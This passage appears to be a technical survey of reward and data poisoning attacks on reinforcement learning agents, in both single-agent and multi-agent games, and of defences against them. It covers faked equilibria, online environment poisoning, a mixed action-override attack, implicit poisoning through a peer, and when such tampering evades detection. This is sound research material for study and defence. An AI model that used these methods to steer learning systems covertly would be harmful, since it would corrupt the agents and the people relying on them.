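In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the attacker does not need dominance to guarantee a unique equilibrium. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a pair of fixed actions is the only equilibrium exactly when it is strict, meaning that each player does worse by changing its own action alone.

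This is because equilibria in zero-sum games are interchangeable. If (a, b) and (c, d) are both equilibria, then (c, b) and (a, d) are too, and all four give the first player the same payoff. Suppose that (a, b) is strict and that another equilibrium uses c instead of a. Then (c, b) would have to give the first player the same payoff as (a, b), but strictness means that it gives less, so no such equilibrium can exist. This argument fails in the earlier game, where (1, 1) and (2, 2) could both be strict equilibria because the agents' interests partly coincide.

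Wu and colleagues describe the attack with two sets of games. The first contains every game in which the target is the only equilibrium. In a table of the first player's rewards, where that player chooses the row, the target entry must be the largest in its column and the smallest in its row, each by a margin of at least ι. The second set contains every game that the learners may infer from the poisoned data. In the simplest case, this is a box around the estimated payoffs, where each payoff can vary by ρ in either direction. The attack is certain to succeed if the second set lies inside the first, so the attacker looks for the smallest edits to the data that move it there. Both sets have flat sides, so a linear program can find those edits by checking the extreme values each payoff could take.

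Matching pennies shows how this works. Each player chooses heads or tails. A wins 1 if the coins match, and B wins 1 if they don't. The table lists A's payoffs, and B's are the negatives of those.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **A plays tails** | −1 | 1 |

In the true game, a predictable player can be exploited, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The attacker wants both to play heads every time. The payoff of 1 for two heads is already the largest in its column, but it must also be at least 0.1 below the other payoff in its row. The attacker can achieve this by raising that other payoff from −1 to 1.1, a total change of 2.1 if the dataset has one record per joint action. If rewards can't exceed 1, the attacker can instead raise it to 1 and lower the payoff for two heads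 to 0.9, which also changes the rewards by a total of 2.1.

B's data now show that tails loses 1.1 against heads, so B plays heads and loses 1 in every round of the real game. It would win every round by switching to tails.

The attack also needs less coverage. Wu and colleagues' condition for a guaranteed attack requires records only for joint actions in which at least one player takes the target action. These joint actions form the target's row and column in the payoff matrix, or 19 of the 100 joint actions when each player has ten actions. They demonstrate this with rock-paper-scissors, using a dataset of five records, one for each joint action that includes rock. To make rock against rock the only equilibrium, the attacker changes the two records in which paper beats rock so that paper loses by 0.01, a total change of 2.02 in the rewards. The dominance attack can't work on this dataset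 because four of the nine joint actions are missing.

When the dominance attack is possible, it can require larger changes to the rewards than the equilibrium attack. Wu and colleagues tested both on a version of matching pennies with random payoffs, drawn between 0 and 1 when the coins match and between −1 and 0 when they don't. In the largest test, the equilibrium attack changed the rewards by a total of 99 on average, and the dominance attack by 198. The difference depends partly on how the changes are counted. In the fixed game above, changing −1 to 1.1 also makes heads dominant for both players, as long as B's rewards remain the exact negatives of A's. The dominance attack treats the two agents' rewards as separate numbers and counts the changes to both, which probably explains most of the factor of two.

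### Mixed equilibria and chosen values

Someone who knows matching pennies would find it odd that two trained players always choose heads, so an attacker may prefer a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random but with probabilities that suit the attacker. Wu and colleagues show that poisoning a dataset can't reliably achieve this when the learners allow for uncertainty. The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on exact payoffs, so learners that consider a range of payoffs will find a range of equilibria. If two heads paid 1.1 instead of 1, for example, A's equilibrium chance of playing heads would drop from 50% to 48.8%.

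The restriction disappears if the players are given the payoff table instead of estimating it from data. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies this case for two-player zero-sum games. An attacker, or a designer who wants a fairer game, can change the table to set both the equilibrium and the game's value, which is the first player's average payoff when both play their equilibrium strategies.

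One example of a fair redesign is a simplified version of Morra, a finger-guessing game, with payoffs 2, −3, −3 and 4. In equilibrium, both players choose the first action 7 times in 12, and the first player loses 1/12 per round on average. Changing the payoffs to 2.04, −2.86, −2.86 and 4 makes the game fair without changing the players' behaviour. An attacker could use the same method to favour one player, and nobody would detect the change from how often the players choose each action.

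Such a change is possible if and only if the value is achievable within the limits on the payoffs and, in every state and at every step, both players randomise over the same number of actions. The second condition is needed because the equilibrium must be unique. In equilibrium, player A's probabilities have to make all the actions that player B uses equally good for B. If A mixes three actions and B only two, A's three probabilities have to satisfy just two equations, one making B's two actions equally good and the other making the probabilities add up to 1. Many mixtures satisfy both, so the equilibrium isn't unique.

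Wu and colleagues look for the smallest change by solving an easier problem that omits one technical condition for uniqueness, then adding a very small random multiple of a game whose only equilibrium is the target. This restores uniqueness with probability 1 and barely affects the size of the change. The computation took roughly 10 seconds on a laptop for games with 512 actions per player, so it is not the main obstacle to an attack once someone has the table.

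They also consider a designer who pays only for changes to the payoffs that the players actually receive. Installing an equilibrium of fixed actions can then cost nothing, because the designer leaves the payoff at the target unchanged and alters only the payoffs for deviating, which the players don't receive. The version of the 4.4 attack that lowers the rewards for action 1 works the same way, except that its false payoffs exist only in the data.

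### How far the assumptions hold

These attacks assume that the attacker can read the whole dataset and edit every agent's rewards. With less access, the attacker may still do harm but miss the target. If the attacker in the first two-agent game can edit only A's rewards, changes totaling 2.2 make action 2 dominant for A, but B's data are still accurate and B keeps playing action 1. The agents end up at (2, 1), where A earns 2 and B earns 1. Both earn less than before, but the attacker wanted a different outcome. If the attacker can edit only half of the records of a joint action, each edit must be twice as large to shift the average by the same amount, which makes the edits easier to notice and may push rewards past their limits.

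More recent papers on single learners assume weaker attackers. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who supplies part of a shared dataset and wants to minimize the agent's reward. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates a limited budget of changes on records with a large gap between the learner's current estimate and the update target, because these records influence the learned values most. Neither attack has the multi-agent guarantee that every learner will adopt a particular policy.

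The proofs also rely on small tables. A robot that learns from camera images almost never sees the same image twice, so its dataset can't cover every state and action. It has to generalise with a neural network, and an edit to one reward then affects the estimates for many similar states. In the vehicle experiment, the learner fits a single formula to all its rewards, so the attacker can choose only target policies that some version of the formula would produce. The result that any target is possible therefore doesn't extend from tables to this learner. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies which environments an attacker can poison when a formula based on features replaces the table, though its victim learns live rather than from a stored dataset.

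In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) argue that Ma and colleagues' attack doesn't scale to learners with neural networks. They also object that it assumes the learner finds the best policy overall. Modern offline learners are usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions that are rare in the dataset. If the dataset mostly shows competent behaviour, a pessimistic learner tends to copy that behaviour even when the rewards are false.

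A dataset with broad coverage therefore contains bad behaviour that an attacker can make look good by raising its rewards. Narrow coverage of good behaviour partly protects a pessimistic learner. Xu and colleagues work within this limit by looking for good and bad policies that the dataset already covers, then changing the rewards to make the good ones look bad and the bad ones look good. Their attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm and can change each record, and the dataset as a whole, only by a limited amount. The attack worked in most of their tests on standard datasets for simulated control tasks. But it aims only to make the learner perform poorly, which is easier than making it learn a chosen policy, and the tests involved one learner at a time.

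Finally, the multi-agent results depend on how the learners choose their strategies. The dominance attack assumes that they play a dominant strategy if one exists, and the zero-sum attack assumes that they compute an equilibrium. Many learners used in practice do neither. An independent learner may ignore the other agents' actions and compare only the average rewards of its own, in which case the dominance attack can fail even if it has made the target strategy dominant.

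Suppose the attacker has raised the rewards for action 2 in the first two-agent game. A's rewards for action 1 are 3 if B plays 1 and 1 if B plays 2, and its rewards for action 2 are 3.1 and 1.1, so action 2 is dominant. Suppose also that the agents usually chose the same action in the recorded episodes, and the dataset has nine records each of (1, 1) and (2, 2) and one each of (1, 2) and (2, 1). The average reward is then (9 × 3 + 1) / 10 = 2.8 for action 1 and (3.1 + 9 × 1.1) / 10 = 1.3 for action 2. An independent learner picks action 1, and the attack fails. To mislead this learner, the attacker would have to change the averages it compares, which requires knowing more about the learner than the dominance attack assumes.

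## What theory shows about corrupting learning in progress

An attacker who edits a stored dataset can finish before training starts. But agents that learn online keep trying the actions the attacker wants them to give up, so the attacker must falsify results for as long as they learn. Whether the attack is practical depends on how many results the attacker must falsify, and on whether fewer need falsifying as training continues.

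### One learner in a poisoned environment

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who controls the rewards and transitions that a single agent experiences. The attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities, but not the agent's learning algorithm. Before training, the attacker designs a false environment in which the target policy, the one the attacker wants the agent to learn, beats every other policy by a chosen margin. During training, the attacker replaces each true reward and next state with one drawn from the false environment. An agent that learns well will then find the target policy.

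Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, if every policy keeps visiting every state, an attacker designing the attack only has to compare the target policy with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions, that means comparing it with nine policies instead of all 511 others.

The two-state example from the previous section shows why an online attacker needs a different false environment. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the attacker wants the agent to move at every step. Swapping the two rewards in the dataset changed them by 4 in total. Online, the swap requires a change of 1 at every step indefinitely, because even an agent that always moves has to receive a false 1 each time. The attacker can change less by leaving the reward for moving alone and reporting −1 instead of 1 for staying. Moving forever is then worth 0 and staying once before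 moving forever is worth −1, so moving is still better by 1. Each stay requires a change of 2, but a move requires none. If the agent takes a random action on one step in ten, it stays on about 5% of steps, and the average change drops from 1 to 0.1 per step.

The attacker also has to alter the reward for nearly every stay. Suppose one stay in four keeps its true reward of 1. If the learner averages its results, the attacker must then report about −1.67 for each of the other three to keep the average at −1. The total change is the same as before, but each false reward is further from any reward the real environment produces.

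Rakhsha and colleagues build this restriction into their online attack, which never alters the reward or transition of a target action. The attacker's average change per step is then at most the largest change to any one state and action, multiplied by the expected share of steps on which the agent departs from the target. In their simulations, the average change kept falling for a learner that explored less and less. A Q-learning agent that explored at a constant rate kept departing from the target, so the average change levelled off. Without the restriction, the total change grew in proportion to time.

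For an agent that simply plans in the false environment, the ranking is reversed. The attacker alters the environment only once, and the unrestricted attack can require much smaller changes because it may also make the target actions look better. But it takes longer to compute. For a chain of 100 states, it took 273 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the restricted attack.

Rakhsha and colleagues also bound the cost of the false environment itself. For each state and action, they multiply the change in reward by a weight Cᵣ and the change in transition probabilities by a weight Cₚ, and then combine the results over all states and actions. Their lower bound is

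cost ≥ χ (1 − γ + γδα) / (2/Cᵣ + γD/Cₚ)

Here χ is the largest amount by which another action beats the target action in the true environment. D is the difference in value between the best and worst states under the target policy. The attacker must keep at least a share δ of every original transition probability, and α measures how much the possible next states overlap for different states and actions. A target far from the best policy therefore requires more poisoning. A large D lowers the bound, because sending the agent to a bad state then does more damage.

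The upper bound comes from an explicit attack. For each action the attacker wants to discourage, the attack redirects transitions from valuable states to the worst state, as long as this takes a smaller weighted change than cutting the reward. It then cuts the reward by whatever amount is still needed. With the weights in the simulations (Cᵣ = 3, Cₚ = 1, γ = 0.99), redirecting a transition takes the smaller weighted change when the two states differ in value by more than about 0.67.

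As with a stored dataset, an attacker who can change rewards without limit can always teach the target policy. Changing only transitions may not be enough, and in a four-state chain no such attack existed for margins above 0.75. Limits on rewards can also defeat the attacker. If rewards in the two-state example can't go below 0, moving already gives the minimum reward, so the attacker can't make staying look worse. The attacker then has to add false rewards for moving at every step.

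### Regret and the redesign of games

With several learners, the attacker needs some assurance that each will respond to the false rewards while the others are still changing, and low regret provides it. An agent's regret is the total reward it would have earned with the best fixed policy, given what the others actually did, minus the total it did earn. An algorithm has low regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If regret is √T after T steps, it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per step drops from 0.01 to 0.001.

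*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) considers a designer who knows the whole game and can change its payoffs. Its methods lead players to choose a target combination of actions frequently, at a small cumulative cost.

Low regret makes this possible because it limits how often players can depart from their target actions. Suppose the designer makes each player's target action dominant by a margin of at least η (eta). Each time a player picks another action, it loses at least η compared with playing the target. A player whose total regret is R can therefore do this at most R/η times. With a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds and η = 0.1, each player departs from the target at most 10,000 times, or in 1% of rounds.

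The total change to rewards stays small if the designer leaves the rewards for the target outcome unchanged. In the previous section's two-agent game, an attacker made action 2 dominant by lowering each agent's reward for action 1 by 1.1. These changes totaled 4.4 in a dataset with one record per joint action. In live play, the designer lowers a reward by 1.1 each time an agent chooses action 1, and changes nothing when both choose action 2. With at most 20,000 such choices between the two agents over a million rounds, the changes total at most 22,000, or 0.022 per round.

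Low regret, normally a sign of a good learning algorithm, helps the attacker here, because the attacker has to give an agent with half the regret at most half as many false rewards before it settles on the target.

### An outsider between the agents and the environment

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) extends this kind of attack to Markov games with many states and steps. The attacker sits between the agents and the environment, sees everything they exchange, and can replace any action before it takes effect and any reward before it arrives. False rewards must stay between 0 and 1, as true rewards do, because a reward of −5 would reveal the attack. Liu and Lai call an attack efficient and successful if both the total amount of tampering and the number of times the agents depart from the target policy grow more slowly than training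 time.

They first show that changing only actions can fail, using this game.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The attacker wants both agents to defect. By replacing actions, the attacker can only swap one of the game's real outcomes for another, and every outcome other than mutual defection has a payoff above 0.1. Mutual defection can therefore look better than the alternatives only if the attacker sometimes replaces it too. To raise its average payoff from 0.1 to 0.19, the attacker has to change defection to cooperation in at least a tenth of the rounds in which both agents defect. The attacker has to keep doing this throughout training, so the number of replaced actions grows in proportion to training time.

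An attacker who can change rewards can easily succeed in this game, because a false reward of 0 for cooperating makes defection dominant. That attack fails in Liu and Lai's second game because the game adds a second step. The attacker again wants both agents to defect in every state. If both defect at the first step, they each get 0.2 and have a 90% chance of moving to a poor state, where mutual defection gives a reward of 0.1, and a 10% chance of moving to a good state, where it gives 0.9. Any other pair of actions at the first step reverses these probabilities.

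Following the target is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. Suppose one agent cooperates at the first step and the attacker reports a reward of 0, the lowest allowed. The second step is still worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 on average, so cooperating remains far better. The attacker must therefore falsify rewards for target actions as well. The smallest change that works is to lower the 0.9 in the good state to just under 0.35. Agents that follow the target reach that state in a tenth of episodes, so the change lowers each agent's reported reward by an average of about 0.055 per episode for as long as training lasts.

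The proof assumes that the attacker's changes depend only on the current step, state and actions. An attacker who remembered the first step could punish agents in the good state only after one of them had cooperated. The agents would then face rewards that depend on history, which a Markov game doesn't allow.

Changing only actions does work when some joint action is worse for every agent than the target, in every state and at every step. In the first game, suppose the target is for A to cooperate and B to defect, which gives each a reward of 0.5. Without the attack, B would get 1 by cooperating instead. The attacker replaces both actions whenever either agent departs from the target. If one agent departs, the replacement is the target pair 75% of the time and mutual defection otherwise. If both depart, each replacement is used half the time. If A complies, B's expected reward for cooperating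 is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 it gets for defecting. Changing only rewards works when the rewards for target actions are high enough. The attacker must be able to cut the reward for any other action by more than the agent could gain over all the remaining steps, without going below 0.

The mixed attack needs neither condition. If an agent picks its target action, the attacker does nothing. If it picks another action, the attacker replaces that action with the target one and reports a reward of 0. The agent can then no longer reach a better state by departing from the target, which is what made the reward attack fail, and the false 0 makes departing immediately unattractive. The attacker needs to know only the target policy, not the rewards, the transitions or the learning algorithms. However, every target action must have a positive expected reward, or a false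 0 would not look worse to the agent.

Let Rₘᵢₙ be the smallest expected reward that any agent gets when all of them follow the target, m the number of agents, and R(T) a bound on each agent's regret after T steps. Then

departures ≤ m R(T) / Rₘᵢₙ and cost ≤ 2m R(T) / Rₘᵢₙ

The reasoning is the same as in the redesigned game. Each departure adds at least Rₘᵢₙ to an agent's regret and at most 2 to the attack cost, 1 for the action and up to 1 for the reward. With two agents, Rₘᵢₙ = 0.1 and a regret of √T for each agent, the total attack cost is at most 40,000 after a million steps, or 0.04 per step. After 100 million steps it is at most 400,000, or 0.004 per step.

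In simulations of the two-step game over 10 million episodes, the mixed attack's cost grew more slowly than training time, while the costs of the two single-channel attacks grew in proportion to it. All three attacks were efficient when Liu and Lai chose a target that met the conditions for the single-channel attacks.

They also consider an attacker that has its own reward function but doesn't know which joint policy would maximise it. This attacker first explores the environment by overriding all the agents' actions, while reporting a reward of 1 to every agent regardless of the action the agent chose. It then runs the mixed attack with the best policy it has found. If exploration takes K^(2/3) of the K episodes (about 46,000 out of 10 million), the total cost also grows in proportion to K^(2/3).

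Liu and Lai tested this on three simulated robots that collect cans and have to manage their batteries. The attacker wanted either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the rewards of the other two, and did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the target from the start. With the experiment's numbers, the formal bound on total tampering is more than three times the total from intervening on every robot at every step, so it gives little information about this case. The bound guarantees that tampering grows slowly in the long run, but the evidence that the attack needs little tampering after 10 million episodes comes from the simulation.

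The mixed attack requires extreme access. An attacker who can override every command to every robot could control the robots directly. The advantage of the attack is that the robots learn the behavior the attacker wants, so the attacker has to override fewer commands as training continues.

### Poisoning through a peer

An attacker without access to anyone's rewards or commands may still control one of the agents. The blocker that made a trained runner fall over was an attack of this kind, but its victim had stopped learning. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study the same kind of access during training in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker fixes the behaviour of the victim's peer, and the victim learns its best response to that behaviour. Changing the peer effectively changes the victim's environment, although every record the victim stores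 is accurate.

The peer has a default policy, and the attacker wants to depart from it as little as possible to avoid suspicion. Writing π₁ for the peer's new policy and π₁⁰ for its default, the problem is:

minimise cost(π₁, π₁⁰), subject to the target beating every other victim policy by a set margin

The margin allows for a victim that learns only a nearly optimal policy. Victim policies that differ from the target only in states the victim never reaches count as matching it. The cost adds up the changes in the peer's action probabilities within each state, then combines these sums across states.

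Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the limits with a one-step game. The peer plays a or b. The victim can play a or b, getting 1 if it matches the peer and 0 if it doesn't, or do nothing and get a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. By default the peer always plays a, so the victim learns to play a. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim expects a reward of p from a and 1 − p from b. One of these is always at least 0.5, so doing nothing, which earns r, can be the best choice by the required margin only if r is at least 0.5 plus that margin. With r = 0.6 and a margin of 0.05, the attacker needs p between 0.45 and 0.55. The value closest to the default of p = 1 is 0.55, which lowers the probability of a by 0.45 and raises that of b by 0.45, a total change of 0.9. With r = 0.4, no behaviour by the peer can make the victim do nothing. An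 attacker who could edit rewards would instead report a value of r above 1.

The attack can't influence a victim whose rewards and transitions don't depend on its peer. Suppose robot B gets 1 for charging its battery and 0 for waiting, and robot A can affect neither these rewards nor where B goes next. A's behaviour then changes neither the Q-value of charging nor that of waiting, so the attacker can't use A to make B wait. Independent rewards alone wouldn't be enough, because if A could block the way to the charger, it could influence B without changing B's rewards.

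Most cases lie between these extremes. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is hard because the peer's policy changes both the victim's reward in each state and how often the victim visits each state, and the constraint multiplies the two. If the peer can't affect transitions, the visiting frequencies don't depend on its policy, and the problem is easy to solve.

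NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so it gives a defender little assurance. An attacker needs to solve only one environment, and a search method that fails on some environments may still succeed on that one.

For attacks that do exist, the cost satisfies

cost ≥ ½ (1 − γ) χ / (max|R₂| + γ max|V|)

where χ is again the largest amount by which another action beats the target action under the default, R₂ is the victim's reward and V is the value of each state when the victim follows the target and the peer its default. In the game with one step, γ = 0, χ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the largest reward is 1, so the bound is 0.2, well below the actual cost of 0.9.

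The upper bound holds when the peer can't affect transitions and the victim keeps visiting every state. It comes from blending the default policy with the peer policy that most favours the target, using just enough of the latter. In the example, the most favourable policy plays a and b equally often, and a blend containing 90% of that policy gives p = 0.55. The formula then gives an upper bound of 1.8 on the cost, twice the true value, because it assumes the two policies have no actions in common.

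Mohammadi and colleagues designed two search methods. The first needs a full model of the environment. It holds fixed how often the victim visits each state, improves the peer's policy by a small step, recalculates the frequencies and repeats. They tested it on a nine-state navigation task, where the victim earned more for matching the peer's direction, and on a warehouse task, where the victim ordered stock and the attacker controlled demand. The method found attacks that changed the peer's default policy considerably less than those found by simple rules or by versions that took large steps or ignored the size of the change. The changes needed grew as the victim became less precise or the attacker controlled a smaller share of the peer's behaviour, until the search found no attack.

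The second method alternates between training neural networks for the peer and for a simulated victim, with no guarantee of success. In its main test, the victim earned more the closer it got to a goal, while the attacker wanted it to stop a certain distance away. Mohammadi and colleagues trained five adversaries for each setting and five new victims against each adversary. When the attacker's objective put enough weight on success, the method generally brought victims closer to the target policy than a peer following fixed rules did. But in the two-dimensional version, training the peer against a simulated victim with random, frozen parameters worked about as well as training it against one that learned, and in the navigation task no method clearly outperformed the others. The evidence that the attacker must model the victim's learning is therefore mixed.

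### False information about one's own rewards

In the attacks above, the victim learns from false rewards or from a peer's altered behaviour. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines a player who instead lies about its own rewards. This attacker knows both players' rewards, while the victim knows only its own and has to rely on outside information about the attacker's. In the following game, the victim chooses the row and its reward is listed first.

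| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim plays down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The victim wants to play down against left and up against right. If it knows the true rewards, it expects left, because the attacker can gain only from left. It plays down, and the attacker gets 0. If the attacker instead convinces the victim that right always gives the attacker a higher reward, the victim expects right and plays up. The attacker then plays left and gets 5, while the victim gets 0 instead of 1.

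The lie works because the victim assumes that its opponent is rational. McMahan and colleagues require only a weak form of this assumption, that the victim expects its opponent to follow a policy if the opponent's stated rewards make that policy strictly dominant. The attacker can then search for the best lie by pretending that each of its actions in turn is dominant. It works out the victim's best response to each lie and its own best reply, then chooses the lie that gives it the highest reward. For games with several steps, it starts at the last step and works backwards. The computation is efficient, but it covers only lies that make some policy dominant, so a more complicated lie might give the attacker a higher reward. The attacker also can't make the victim adopt any policy it likes, because the victim still responds sensibly to its own true rewards.

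A victim that distrusts the stated rewards is only partly protected. If it ignores them and guards against the worst case, it plays up and down with equal probability, and its expected reward is 0.5 whatever the attacker does. This is better than being fooled, but worse than the 1 it would get with accurate information. The attacker can predict this strategy, so it plays left and gets 2.5 on average.

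This attack counts as poisoning when the victim computes its policy in advance from the false information, because the policy then stays wrong until someone corrects the information and recomputes it. If the victim instead receives information about its opponent's rewards before every game and computes a new policy each time, the false information works like a false observation and the attack is manipulation. McMahan and colleagues distinguish their attack from ordinary reward poisoning because the victim's own rewards remain accurate.

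The victim in McMahan and colleagues' model plans and doesn't learn from play. A victim that learned online would repeatedly see the attacker play left, earn 0 where it expected 1, and have reason to switch to down. The theory therefore applies best to single encounters, or to policies that are frozen after training. The paper reports no experiments.

### Access, knowledge, guarantee and cost

The table compares the four ways of attacking a learner in a multi-agent setting.

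| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game redesign (Ma, Wu and Zhu) | All players' payoffs | The whole game | Low-regret players choose the target frequently | Small in total |
| Mixed attack (Liu and Lai) | Every agent's actions and rewards, at every step | The target policy | Low-regret agents depart from the target ever more rarely | Grows no faster than the agents' regret |
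| Implicit poisoning (Mohammadi and colleagues) | The peer's behaviour | The environment and the victim's rewards, for the first search method | The target is the victim's best response, if the search finds a solution | Change from the peer's default behaviour |
| Lying about rewards (McMahan and colleagues) | The victim's information about the attacker | Both players' rewards, the transitions and how the victim forms beliefs | The attacker's best worst-case payoff among lies that make a policy dominant | Not counted |

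An attacker with less access generally gets a weaker guarantee, but doesn't necessarily need less knowledge. The mixed attack needs the most access and the least knowledge. By overriding an action, the attacker makes the outcome of a departure predictable and doesn't have to know what would have happened otherwise.

The attack measures don't share a common scale. An override counts as 1 in Liu and Lai's measure, but the attacker has to break into a robot's control system before making the first one. Changing a peer from always playing action a to playing it 55% of the time counts as 0.9, and may only require owning the peer.

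The guarantees also depend on the number of learners. Mohammadi and colleagues study one victim and one peer and leave larger groups as an open problem. With two or more victims, the attacker would have to predict which equilibrium they reach together. Liu and Lai avoid this by making the target dominant for every agent, which is possible only because their attacker can intervene on all of them.

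The mixed attack and implicit poisoning also leave different evidence for a defender. Comparing each robot's commands with its movements would expose the mixed attack, but only while robots still depart from the target. If departures grow like √T, half of them occur in the first quarter of training, so a check near the end would find few overrides. Implicit poisoning never creates false records, so a defender would have to notice that the peer is behaving unusually.

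## What can be proved about learners that resist corrupted data

A defender often can't tell which records are false, but can still train agents in a way that limits the damage. The proofs assume that the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible, or altered at most a certain share of the records or a certain number of episodes. Most of the proofs cover a single agent, and groups are much harder to protect.

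### Working back from the poisoned rewards

An attacker who makes the smallest changes that achieve a goal leaves a pattern in the data. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this pattern to protect a single agent. Their attacker knows the true environment and changes the rewards by the smallest Euclidean distance that makes the target policy beat every other policy by a set margin. The agent knows the transition probabilities and the false rewards, but not the true rewards.

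In an invented example with one state and three actions, the true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The attacker wants the agent to choose B, so B's reward must appear at least 0.2 higher than the others. The smallest change that achieves this lowers A to 0.4 and raises B to 0.6. C is already more than 0.2 below B, so the attacker doesn't change it. An undefended agent chooses B and earns its true reward of 0.

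The defender notices that B leads A by exactly 0.2, which is where an attacker would have stopped. B leads C by 1.6, more than an attacker would have needed, so C's reward must be accurate. The true rewards were therefore 0.4 + α for A and 0.6 − α for B, where α is some number that isn't negative. If α is 0, nobody tampered with the data. The defender doesn't know α, so it solves this problem:

maximise over policies π the minimum over R of score(π, R)

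Here R ranges over all the reward functions that the attack would have turned into the observed one. The score is the discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ, which in this example equals the average reward per step.

If the agent chose B more often than A, a large α would make its true reward arbitrarily low. It must therefore choose A at least as often as B. Among such policies, an even split between A and B has the highest score under the observed rewards, 0.5. Its true score is also 0.5, compared with 0 for the undefended agent and 1 for the best policy.

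In larger environments, the agent finds the defence policy by solving a linear program in which each suspicious action adds one constraint. The agent can calculate this policy's score under the poisoned rewards. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the policy's true score is never lower than that, a guarantee that does not hold for the target policy.

It is less certain that the defence policy will outperform the target policy. If actions have little effect on which states come next, and the two policies score similarly under the poisoned rewards, the defence can remove about half of the loss from the attack. If actions have more effect on which states come next, the defence policy can be worse than the target policy for some of the possible true rewards.

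The guarantee also fails if the attacker measures changes differently. The linear-program attacks on stored datasets minimise the sum of absolute changes. By that measure, no attack in the example needs a smaller total change than raising B from 0 to 1.2 and leaving A at 1. The defender then sees rewards of 1 and 1.2, splits its choices evenly and calculates a floor of 1.1, but earns only 0.5.

The defender also has to guess the attacker's margin. Guessing too high does no harm if an attack did take place, because the defender can read the true margin from the smallest lead in the poisoned data. If the guess is too low, the defence has no effect. A defender who expected a margin of at most 0.1 would consider B's lead of 0.2 genuine and choose B. An attacker who knows the guess can exceed it, but this requires a larger attack. In the example, raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the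 size of the attack from 0.85 to 1.06.

A high guess can also reduce performance on clean data. If the true rewards were 0.4 and 0.6, the cautious agent would still split its choices and earn 0.5 instead of 0.6.

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on small tabular problems. In a navigation task with nine states, the target policy scored −0.26 and the best policy 0.45, and the defence clearly improved on the target whenever the guessed margin was high enough. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because the suspicious leads no longer matched the margin exactly. Accepting approximate matches helped, but could lower performance when there was no noise.

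### When a share of the records may be anything

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's method can assume a limit on how much data the attacker altered. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker read a whole dataset and replace a share ε of its records with anything, then ask how close a single learner can get to the best policy.

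Their results cover environments in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. A table is the special case with one feature for each combination of state and action. For episodes of H steps with average rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that every learning algorithm has some environment in which the attacker can cause a loss of order

d × H × ε

To see why, take a single state with ten actions, a single step and a million records, 100,000 for each action. Rewards are either 0 or 1, and ε is 1%, so the attacker can alter 10,000 records, a tenth of the records for one action. Suppose the average reward in the data is 0.55 for action X and 0.5 for action Y. X's true average may be 0.55, or it may be 0.45 and the attacker may have changed 10,000 of its zeros to ones. The learner cannot tell which, and whichever action it picks, its expected reward is 0.05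 below that of the better action in one of the two cases.

More data wouldn't help, because the attacker could alter more records too. The loss grows with d because the learner estimates many separate rewards from one dataset, and the attacker can concentrate all the false records on one of them. When a learner estimates only one average, falsifying 1% of the records affects only 1% of the data used for that estimate. The lower bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner decides in advance how often to sample each action.

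Zhang and colleagues also design a learner and prove an upper bound on its loss from corruption. The learner works backwards from the last step of the episode, estimating Q-values at each step with robust regression, which limits how much a minority of bad records can change the fit. If the data cover every feature well, the loss from corruption is at most of order H³dε. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H², which is 100 for an episode of ten steps. The learner needs to know ε only if the regression method does.

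Coverage limits how much corruption this learner can tolerate. In the tabular setting, let ξ be the share of records that belong to the rarest state-action pair. If ε is larger than ξ, the attacker can rewrite every record for that pair, and the upper bound no longer guarantees anything.

### Why the learner may need to know ε

Many datasets cover only some policies well. Zhang and colleagues handle these with a pessimistic learner, which lowers its estimates for actions with few records. Given enough clean data, it finds the best policy that the dataset covers. With corrupted data, the bound on its loss grows with √ε instead of ε, a large difference when ε is small. If ε is 0.01%, for example, √ε is 1%.

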